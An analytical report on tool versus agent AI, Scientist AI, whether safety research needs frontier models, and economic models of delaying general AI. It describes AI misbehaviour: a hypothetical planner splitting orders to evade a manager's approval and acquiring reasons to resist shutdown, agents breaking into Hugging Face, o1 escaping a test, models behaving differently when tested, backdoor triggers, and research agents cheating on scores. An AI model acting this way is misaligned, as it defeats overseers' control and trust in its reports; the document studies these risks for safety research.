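He applies this to a standard worry, that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Medical research involves many tasks, such as developing techniques, running experiments and choosing between proposals. Separate systems could do these, with doctors, patients and regulators overseeing the work, and Drexler sees no clear technical advantage in handing the whole project to one agent. He accepts that AI will take over decisions that depend on speed, as in missile defence. But he expects leaders to keep strategic decisions, because they usually have time to think, and because a system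 that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the idea with Drexler, agrees that services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a superhuman AGI. However, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Some work is hard to split between services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service could understand the ideas and pass them to another that wrote the essay. If many services need the same skills, merging them is also more efficient.

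Ngo also argues that an overseer able to combine the services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry out long plans. Companies would also want fewer people in the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy, the company has little reason to keep that person, and the owners might give the combined system a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees about this danger and takes it more seriously than other threats. Drexler warns in his own report that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that linked services might start to behave like agents without anyone intending it.

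### How a set of services becomes an agent

A hypothetical online shop buys three AI services and links them together. One searches the web, one writes code, and one places orders with suppliers.

| What the shop has | What it can do | Who chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate services | Each does one thing when asked | An employee |
| The same, with a planner | Divides a request into steps and calls the services | The planner, until the request is finished |
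| The same, with memory | Also uses what it learned from earlier requests | The planner, until the request is finished |
| The same, with a standing goal | Also starts new work whenever this would serve the goal | The planner, indefinitely |

Suppose an employee wants to move her shop's website to a cheaper host. With separate AI services, she searches for a host, asks for a program to transfer the files, and orders the new hosting. A planner can do all of this after one instruction. It is already an agent, because it chooses and carries out a series of actions. But its work ends when the website has moved, so switching it off afterwards would not interfere with any goal of its own.

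Memory makes the planner more useful. For example, it may record that orders above $500 wait two days for the manager's approval and that smaller ones go through immediately. This would help the employee plan a delivery.

Then the shop tells the planner to keep the website running at the lowest possible cost. This job never ends. The planner can't fix the next fault if somebody switches it off, so staying on now serves the goal, as would having more money and more passwords. When the planner needs a $900 part quickly, it can avoid the manager by placing two orders of $450. Nobody told it to evade supervision. The purchasing service hasn't changed, and a test of that service would show only that it places individual orders correctly.

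So the properties people fear in a general agent, such as reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources, appear most clearly when the shop adds the standing goal. They also depend on whether the planner can notice opportunities to do these things and is free to act on them. A long but finite task can have a similar effect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face only had to pass a test, but some spent days collecting access and credentials. The shop should therefore limit how long each job runs and what the planner may do without asking. A limit on total monthly spending would also catch the two smaller orders that the limit on single orders missed.

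The example also shows why a portfolio of narrow models might not replace a general one. The three services may be narrow, but a planner that deals with suppliers, software and money needs broad knowledge, so the obvious choice is a general language model. The shop could instead use a fixed program that checks three suppliers' prices every Monday and emails them to the manager. That would avoid using a general model, but the program couldn't adapt if a supplier went bankrupt.

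### Scientist AI

Bengio would keep the broad knowledge and remove the goals. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions. It gives each answer a probability by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, if the theory is true)

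Scientist AI is meant to check other AI systems as well as help scientists. Suppose the shop's AI planner is about to send customer records to a new supplier, and the shop asks Scientist AI how likely this is to expose the records to thieves. Scientist AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to the supplier being honest, in which case the risk of a leak is 2 per cent, and 0.1 to it being a fraud, in which case the risk is 50 per cent. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, or 6.8 per cent. If the shop accepts at most 5 per cent, the software blocks the transfer. A checker that considered only the most likely theory, that the supplier is honest, would have estimated 2 per cent and allowed it.

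Today's language models learn largely by imitating what people write, and people sometimes lie and protect their own interests. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people write and act as they do. To keep it from developing goals anyway, its training would reward accurate explanations, regardless of what its answers caused in the real world. It could also make predictions about an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no influence. Otherwise its predictions could be self-fulfilling. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election might help the candidate win.

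The proposal partly answers Gwern's argument about learning. Bengio and colleagues think a system could use its probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative, and people could then run it. Karnofsky suggested much the same for tools in general. This would keep some of the benefit of choosing which data to collect, though people would run the experiments more slowly than an agent would.

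Bengio and colleagues offer a research plan that leaves much unsolved, and they describe their safeguards as ways to reduce the risk that agency emerges. With limited computing power, the system could only approximate the correct probabilities, though they expect it to become more accurate and safer as that power grows. The checker also needs a definition of harm. The shop can ask about a data leak, but Bengio and colleagues concede that it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case.

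LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, has adopted the design principle that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world should turn out. In July 2026 it announced a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without goals of its own, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The framework helps state the claim precisely, but a proof still depends on its assumptions, and only experiments can establish how closely a large trained network satisfies them.

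Even a perfect Scientist AI would leave some problems. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answer. Predictions that assume the system has no influence on the world can also be wrong. Gwern notes that navigation apps change the traffic because so many drivers follow them. A traffic forecast that leaves out this effect may send all those drivers down the same side street. But Scientist AI has an advantage over Karnofsky's tools, because a company could use it to check agents without giving them up.

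### From chatbots to agents

The chatbots of 2023 resembled Karnofsky's tools. They had broad knowledge, gave answers and mostly left people to act on them. They had gained most of that knowledge by predicting text from a fixed collection. This favoured the case for tool AI, because a system evidently doesn't need to act in the world to become general.

It was also easy to turn these models into agents. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could play the part of an agent after training only to predict text. If a model can predict what a capable agent would do next, a short program can carry out that action, feed the result back to the model and prompt it for the next action. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting, so they can also add the acting later.

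Companies did turn AI tools into agents, and they trained models to do well as agents. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading companies were concentrating on agents for almost every kind of human task. Coding agents then spread quickly, which Gwern's economic argument explains well, because a programmer would rather have a working program than advice on writing one. The learning argument has gained some support too. OpenAI's o3 did better at programming contests than its hand-tuned predecessor, and it had learned on its own to use some of its computation to check its answers.

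Drexler's predictions were less accurate about how companies would build AI. He doubted that training one system on very different tasks would have a compelling advantage over combining specialised parts. A single language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. By 2023 Drexler had acknowledged that such models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He was closer on how companies would use AI. Many give a general model a limited job, and most of the agents in the tests described earlier scored higher when set up for one domain. Some products have also remained tools, such as OpenEvidence, which doctors consult while still treating patients themselves.

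The agents now on sale look most like Ngo's overseer, since a general model makes the plan and calls on search, code and other services. So far they mostly work on tasks set by a person, and companies have not generally handed their whole business to a planner with a standing goal. This fits Drexler's prediction that leaders will keep strategic decisions, but it is weak evidence for it, because today's systems still make mistakes that a good manager would catch.

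Developers turned AI tools into agents by giving them the means to act, because customers would pay for it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, agrees that laboratories build agents for business reasons. But it also claims that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers want that. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for both explanations. OpenAI had deliberately trained its research model to persist and cooperate, but had not intended it to attack other companies. A rule about what companies may sell could keep many systems as tools if demand is the main cause, but regulators would have to look at training as well if effective training is enough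 to make models driven.

### Tools bounded by law

Between 2023 and 2026, companies were mostly free to turn general models into agents. Their choices are therefore good evidence of how the market behaves without regulation, but only weak evidence of how regulation would change it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there".

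*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that restricting agents while promoting tools would probably not work, because researchers will build agents anyway. Years of work on better tools would then make the eventual agents more dangerous, since each could start with an excellent planner. The post therefore raises the possibility of speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on tools that plan. Recent history partly supports the worry, because companies built their agents on models that already had broad knowledge. But speeding up agents makes sense only if restricting them is sure to fail, and the post's alternative would bring the danger sooner while delaying the useful tools.

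A law could require human approval for certain actions, or forbid companies from giving an AI a standing goal and its own budget. Such a law would be easier to enforce against an airline or a hospital than against a hobbyist who downloads a model and writes a planner for it.

The share of time taken up by human approval would vary a great deal. If a committee spends a week approving a two-year drug trial, removing the committee would save about 1 per cent of the time. Drexler notes that law and regulation often already make human oversight compulsory in medical research. In the programming example, the check took more than three quarters of the time once the AI had become faster, so companies would have a much stronger reason to avoid it. They might also keep the approval step without checking properly. Gwern cites signs that operational pressure in America's military drone programme was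 slowly turning the people in charge into rubber stamps. To prevent this, a law would have to guarantee reviewers enough time to check properly, and companies would have to pay for that time.

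## Does safety research need more general models to study?

Delay makes general systems safer only if researchers use the time to learn how to control them. Many people at the labs believe researchers have to build such systems to learn this. If they are right, holding back generality until safety research catches up would also hold back the research.

### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) presents this argument as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic thought effective safety work on small models was conceivable but impractical, for four reasons. The most serious problems might arise only in systems with near-human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to study how safety problems and methods change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, only work on large models can provide convincing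 evidence of the danger. *The Checklist*, a plan for succeeding at AI safety, likewise treats safety work as largely dependent on access to frontier technology.

The argument suits a company that sells frontier models, but Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public.

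Anthropic makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others: some failures do not show up in weaker models, some methods cannot be tested on weaker models, and researchers need capable models as assistants. The modest form of each claim is that researchers need models as capable as today's, and the strong form is that they need more capable ones. For example, a failure that is absent from small models may be easy to study in models already on sale. A freeze at today's level would hinder safety research only if the strong form of at least one claim were true.

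### Failures that appear in larger models

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the test a poor guide. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

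Part of this ability exists in much smaller models. Heidari and colleagues examined six models that anyone can download, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They wrote sixteen pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity across the pairs to make a probe, a simple measure for sorting other prompts. In every model, the probe's best score for telling real conversations from benchmark questions was above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chats in style, which may account for part of the score. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

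It is unclear how this signal changes with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports steady growth from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but it leaves out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) includes them. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the probe's score rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. A researcher with only the smaller models could not have predicted the scores of the larger ones, which supports Anthropic's point about watching how properties change.

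Whether detecting a test changes a model's behaviour matters more, and here the stronger models do seem to differ. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added such reasoning. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on freely available reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most a small effect on their answers. The two experiments measured different behaviour, so the contrast is only suggestive.

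Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general, is a clearer case of a failure that can be missed in small models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and twelve freely available models to write insecure code, then asked them to complete sentences on unrelated subjects. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the other twelve showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The size at which it appears depends on the training. In an earlier experiment they cite, which used medical data, a model with 32 billion parameters showed misalignment at a rate of about 42 per cent, against 0 to 9 per cent for one with 8 billion.

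Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early could often have prevented the misalignment, because the models learned to write insecure code first. In five of the seven affected training runs, the researchers could have stopped before the models became misaligned and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. This research needed large models, but existing ones were enough.

Amodei makes a similar point about agents. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The Hugging Face incident supports his point, since it required agents that could hack, persist and cooperate. A freeze in 2023 would have prevented both such behaviour and the chance to observe it.

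### Testing methods on small models

Biologists study diseases in "model organisms" such as mice and flies, and AI researchers have borrowed the term for models that they deliberately give a dangerous trait. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes how researchers can study the parts of a feared failure one at a time in artificial conditions, then make the conditions gradually more realistic. Even Anthropic, the leading advocate of frontier research, was planning in 2023 to use small models for this work because, it said, giving dangerous traits to a highly capable model would itself be a risk.

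Some methods carry over from one model size to another. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a model with half a billion parameters that researchers trained to misbehave whenever its input contained a trigger. The researchers found a change to the model's internal activity that nearly always prevented this. They then translated the change for two other models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to below 5 per cent. But the largest language model in these demonstrations had 8 billion parameters, making it far smaller than frontier models.

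Upadhyay and colleagues at the company Martian want the law to make laboratories publish a small version of each of their frontier models, with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters. They estimate that one with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. This would help outside researchers, but the small model learns partly by imitating the large one, so a laboratory would have to build the large one first.

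Other results may not carry over to frontier models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones exploited simulated users less in one harmful way. The paper says it is an open question whether this holds at the frontier.

Anthropic gave two examples of methods that need a large model: Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects answers according to written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Neither method can be tested with a model that cannot follow an argument, which was a serious obstacle for small models in 2023. Many of today's general models are good enough for such experiments, but they cannot show how debate would work between systems whose arguments are too advanced for any human judge to follow.

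### Capable models as research assistants

The third claim has the best recent evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do alignment research. The study covered ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, the agents tried to repair a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

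Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests, using the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

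share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rises from 60 to 80 out of 100, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The program combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one test. It also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at school mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

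The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

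Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in some it had tried to disguise forbidden training data.

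In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score was 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Anthropic could therefore use one model to help align a slightly stronger one. The test covered only the ten chosen failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through long training on other tasks.

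This is good evidence that capable models speed up some safety research, but the models that did the work are already on sale and would still be available under a freeze. The strong form of the claim is about problems that today's agents cannot handle. Chen and colleagues say the main ones are failures that nobody has a test for yet and failures that appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A better assistant might help with these problems, but its mistakes would also be harder to catch. An agent may get away with cheating on a question nobody can check, whereas on an easily measured task it would get a bad score.

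### What a freeze would leave to study

Amodei thinks the case for slowing down has changed since 2023, when he saw little that researchers could have done with extra time. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He uses this to argue for pacing, but it also supports a freeze. If today's models can occupy researchers for years, labs do not have to build the next one to give them something to study.

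Much work remains unfinished. Even for models that anyone can download, researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows with size. Nobody has repeated the Hugging Face test with one cause removed at a time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that safety progress at each stage takes time, and that a developer who moves on too early may never get another chance. The essay also describes automated alignment research as highly valuable. A freeze would let that research continue without the models under study changing every few months.

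A freeze would limit researchers to existing models, which may not have the failures that matter most. Ten years of work on them would not reveal a problem that first appears in a more capable system. Supporters can reply that small steps would be safer after a freeze than now, because researchers would have better tools for examining each new model. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment requires 10 to 30 years of sequential work, which more researchers or faster agents could not shorten much. If it does, Amodei's year or two would be far too short.

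Another objection to frontier research is that it may raise capability as fast as safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything besides general ability. It reduced the results of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests to one capability score, which explained about 71 per cent of the variation. It then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tend to rank lower on safety.

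| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

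A company could train a larger model, see its scores rise on the first three benchmarks and announce progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Their finding is about the benchmarks, and a safety method may still make a given model safer. The finding also describes the models of 2024. Some later work has better separated safety from ability. MASK, a benchmark from 2025, tests models for lying rather than factual error, and Chen and colleagues measured safety gains while checking that ability stayed about the same.

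Safety progress can still leave people worse off if use grows faster. Suppose a new model causes a serious incident in one task out of 2,000, half as often as the old one, but people give it ten times as many tasks because it is more capable. There would be five times as many incidents. For total harm to fall, safety has to improve by more than the combined growth in use and damage per incident.

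### When would safety research have caught up?

No one can check whether safety research has caught up without specifying how to measure it. Labs and their critics have not agreed on a measure, but researchers already use methods that suggest one for each field.

| Field | Possible measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How often a model seriously misbehaves in realistic tests new to its developer, including when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested | Failures that nobody thought to test for |
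| Interpretability, reading a model's internal workings | How many hidden flaws one team can find after another team has planted them | Natural flaws that look different from planted ones |
| Monitorability | How many planted violations people or programs catch from a model's reasoning and actions | Violations by a model that knows how the monitor works |

Anthropic's published alignment goal is that its models should not cause harm on their own and should consistently follow its written constitution. "Consistently" would need to be defined by a number and a list of conditions, and the conditions are hard to get right. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes became more likely to misbehave when Anthropic suppressed its remarks about being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security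 Institute, notes that a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever the stakes are unusually high. But if real high-stakes work makes the model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour in that work.

A perfect alignment score would not prove that a model is safe. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a model which passes very hard tests might be safe or might only be pretending to be, and that only interpretability offered much hope of distinguishing the two. Amodei describes the aim of interpretability as a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. The probes for evaluation awareness are far from that, since they detect one broad distinction imperfectly and barely predict whether a model will mention a test.

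Researchers need to plant violations to measure how well agents can be monitored, because a count of the cheating people have caught leaves out the cheating they missed. The catch rate a monitor needs depends on how often agents misbehave and how much harm they could do. If agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of a million runs, a monitor that caught 99 per cent of the 24,000 attempts would miss 240. That might be acceptable if the agents were resubmitting homework, but not if they were attacking power stations.

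The two sides would probably set different safety standards. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. He would presumably accept good test results for each new model. Tegmark wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, which successful tests could not provide for situations they did not cover. Aguirre also wants guaranteed control before anyone builds full AGI. Pacing could therefore begin with today's methods, while a ban on Tegmark's or Aguirre's terms would last until researchers had developed much stronger methods.

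More people might accept a test of prediction. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to forecast the failures of the next generation of models from what researchers know about the current one. If laboratories had to publish these forecasts before training a new model, outsiders could count the serious failures that the forecasts missed. Several generations with no serious failures missed would be good evidence that safety research had caught up. This test requires new models, so it suits pacing better than an indefinite freeze. During a freeze, researchers could still practise by using smaller models to forecast the behaviour of existing large ones.

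### Freezing and withdrawing

Withdrawing general models would damage this research much more than freezing them would. Under a freeze, researchers would keep both the models they study and the assistants that help them. They could also retrain existing models if the rule allowed fine-tuning. And they would keep learning from ordinary use, which is hard to imitate in a laboratory. Heidari and colleagues, for example, took their real conversations from WildChat, a large collection of exchanges between users and a chatbot.

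If the law withdrew models from the market but let laboratories keep them for research, outside researchers would bear most of the loss. Anthropic says that paid API access is not enough for work on interpretability, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI but could not save the intermediate versions that would have shown when to stop, so they had to slow the training down instead. Withdrawal would end even this limited access. Outsiders would then depend on models people had already downloaded, which a government could hardly recall, and on whatever the laboratories chose to publish about the rest.

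## When is delay worth its cost?

Even if researchers used a freeze on general AI well, it would harm other people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day among the harms of doing without superintelligence. That is about 62 million a year. Delay would lose however many of those lives general AI would have saved, along with the extra income it would have brought. In return, disaster would be less likely when general AI did arrive. A good set of narrow models improves this trade-off, because people don't have to wait for the benefits those models already supply.

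### A worked example

Suppose general AI would bring benefits worth *G* a year, and narrow models can supply a share *f* of them in the meantime. Each year of waiting then costs (1 − *f*)*G*. If developers launched general AI today, it would cause a disaster with probability *p*, at a cost of *L*. Safety work lowers this probability by the same proportion every year, so after *T* years it is *p*·exp(−*T*/*k*). The constant *k* is the number of years the probability takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value, so a small *k* means fast progress. The expected total cost is

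(1 − *f*)·*G*·*T* + *p*·*L*·exp(−*T*/*k*)

It pays to keep waiting as long as the second term falls faster than the first one rises. They balance when the delay is

*k*·ln[*p*·*L* / (*k*·(1 − *f*)·*G*)]

If this is negative, the best delay is zero. The table uses invented values: a 10 per cent chance of disaster today, and a disaster as bad as losing 100 years of general AI's benefits.

| Share of benefits from narrow models | Best delay if *k* = 5 | Risk at launch | Best delay if *k* = 20 | Risk at launch |
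|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 5% | None | 10% |
| Half | 6.9 years | 2.5% | None | 10% |
| Four fifths | 11.5 years | 1% | 18.3 years | 4% |

With *k* = 5, waiting at first lowers the expected loss by 2*G* a year. Without narrow models, it forgoes only *G* a year in benefits, so it is worth waiting until the risk has halved. With *k* = 20, waiting lowers the expected loss by only 0.5*G* a year, which doesn't justify forgoing *G*. A portfolio of narrow models that supplies half the benefits reduces the forgone benefits to 0.5*G* a year, the break-even point. Any better portfolio makes waiting worthwhile, and the wait can be long because safety progress is slow.

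The portfolio also makes the delay more valuable. Launching immediately has an expected loss of 10*G*. With *k* = 5, the best delay reduces this to 8.5*G* without narrow models, and to 6*G* if they supply half the benefits.

The share of benefits matters here, not the share of tasks. Narrow models might handle most office work and still supply little of *G* if the main benefit of general AI would be new cures. Today's general models would also raise *f*, as long as a freeze left them in use.

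Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, which implies a small *k*. If *k* is 1, the best delay is 2.3 years without a portfolio of narrow models and 3 years with one that supplies half the benefits. But if alignment takes decades of sequential work, the risk might stay at 10 per cent for 15 years and then nearly disappear, rather than falling steadily. Waiting would then forgo benefits worth 15*G* without narrow models, more than the 10*G* it would save, but only 7.5*G* if they supplied half the benefits.

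The size of the loss from a disaster matters just as much. A hundred years of benefits might be a fair estimate for a terrible disaster from which people recover, but it is low for human extinction. Raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 years of benefits increases the best delay with *k* = 20 from zero to 32 years, even without a portfolio.

The formula's largest omission is rivals, because it assumes that one decision-maker controls when general AI arrives. If a competitor will launch in two years anyway, a laboratory that waits seven years gives up benefits and may prevent very little risk. The formula also treats narrow models as harmless, though a powerful model of viruses could cause a disaster. Finally, it assumes that the benefits of general AI stay the same from year to year, that people know *p* and *k*, and that other dangers, such as war and pandemics, add nothing to the harm of waiting.

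It also leaves out the effect of a badly drafted rule on the portfolio. Gans (2024) cites research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability law. If a rule against general AI similarly deterred developers of narrow medical tools, *f* would fall and the losses from waiting would grow.

### Income or longer lives

Economists have built more detailed models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly industries should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence. Their answers range from no delay to a delay of more than half a century, largely because they start from different assumptions.

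| Model | Main benefit | What a disaster does | What waiting achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Higher income, and in some versions longer lives | Kills everyone | Nothing |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Faster growth of output | Causes lasting damage in industries that cannot switch back | Shows whether the technology is dangerous |
| Bostrom | Much longer lives | Kills everyone | Makes the technology safer |

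Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction. The expected loss from another year of AI is then 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's. The gain is 10 per cent, so people should use it. If the annual chance of extinction is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent, which exceeds the gain, and they should stop immediately.

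Even at 1 per cent, people should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption as they get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if wellbeing has an upper limit, they should stop much sooner. In Jones's main example of this kind, they stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

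Longer lives change the result, because people can weigh years of life directly against the risk of death. In a second version of the model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at launch. If consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, people should accept a risk of at most 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth, and at most 7.1 per cent even for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, the acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent.

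The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on what narrow medical models can achieve. Suppose they halve the death rate without general AI. General AI would then add only income, and Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 4.3 per cent instead of 29. If narrow models achieve half of that reduction, the figure is about 18 per cent. A laboratory that cites cures to justify taking a large risk therefore has to show that narrow models could not find them.

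Bostrom expects far more from medicine. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence could give people only 60 more years, the limit would be 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on a cure for ageing that nobody has yet found.

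### What waiting achieves

Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) cannot show how long to wait for safer AI, because the risk in it never falls. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code in August 2025, found that pausing is best in some cases.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting lets people learn whether the technology is dangerous but does not make it safer. In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot give it up. Under these assumptions, if no disaster occurs, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Industries should therefore adopt the technology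 gradually, starting with those where it could do least harm.

In one version of the example, the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and full adoption should take about 40 years. In another, it grows at 3.8 per cent and full adoption should take almost 60. The old technology grows at 2 per cent in both. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because, under the model's assumptions, a more capable technology does more damage, and a short delay loses only a small part of future gains when those gains are very large. If the possible damage is small compared with the benefit, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

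These results support caution about using general AI, but they are weaker evidence for not building it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many industries use the technology. But if nobody had built a system, twenty years without a disaster would be little evidence that it was safe. The economists recognise that early use might teach people more and might also increase the risk. They also show that private companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

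Bostrom assumes that waiting makes AI safer by a fixed percentage each year, as in the worked example. For someone who counts only years of life, his best delay is

(1/*r*)·ln[*p*·(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, *m*₀ is today's death rate and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

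| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Extra years add less to an already long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

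The technology is the same in every row of the last column, yet the best delay rises from zero to 29 years and then falls back to zero. When safety progress is slow, the best delay depends mainly on how people value their own future.

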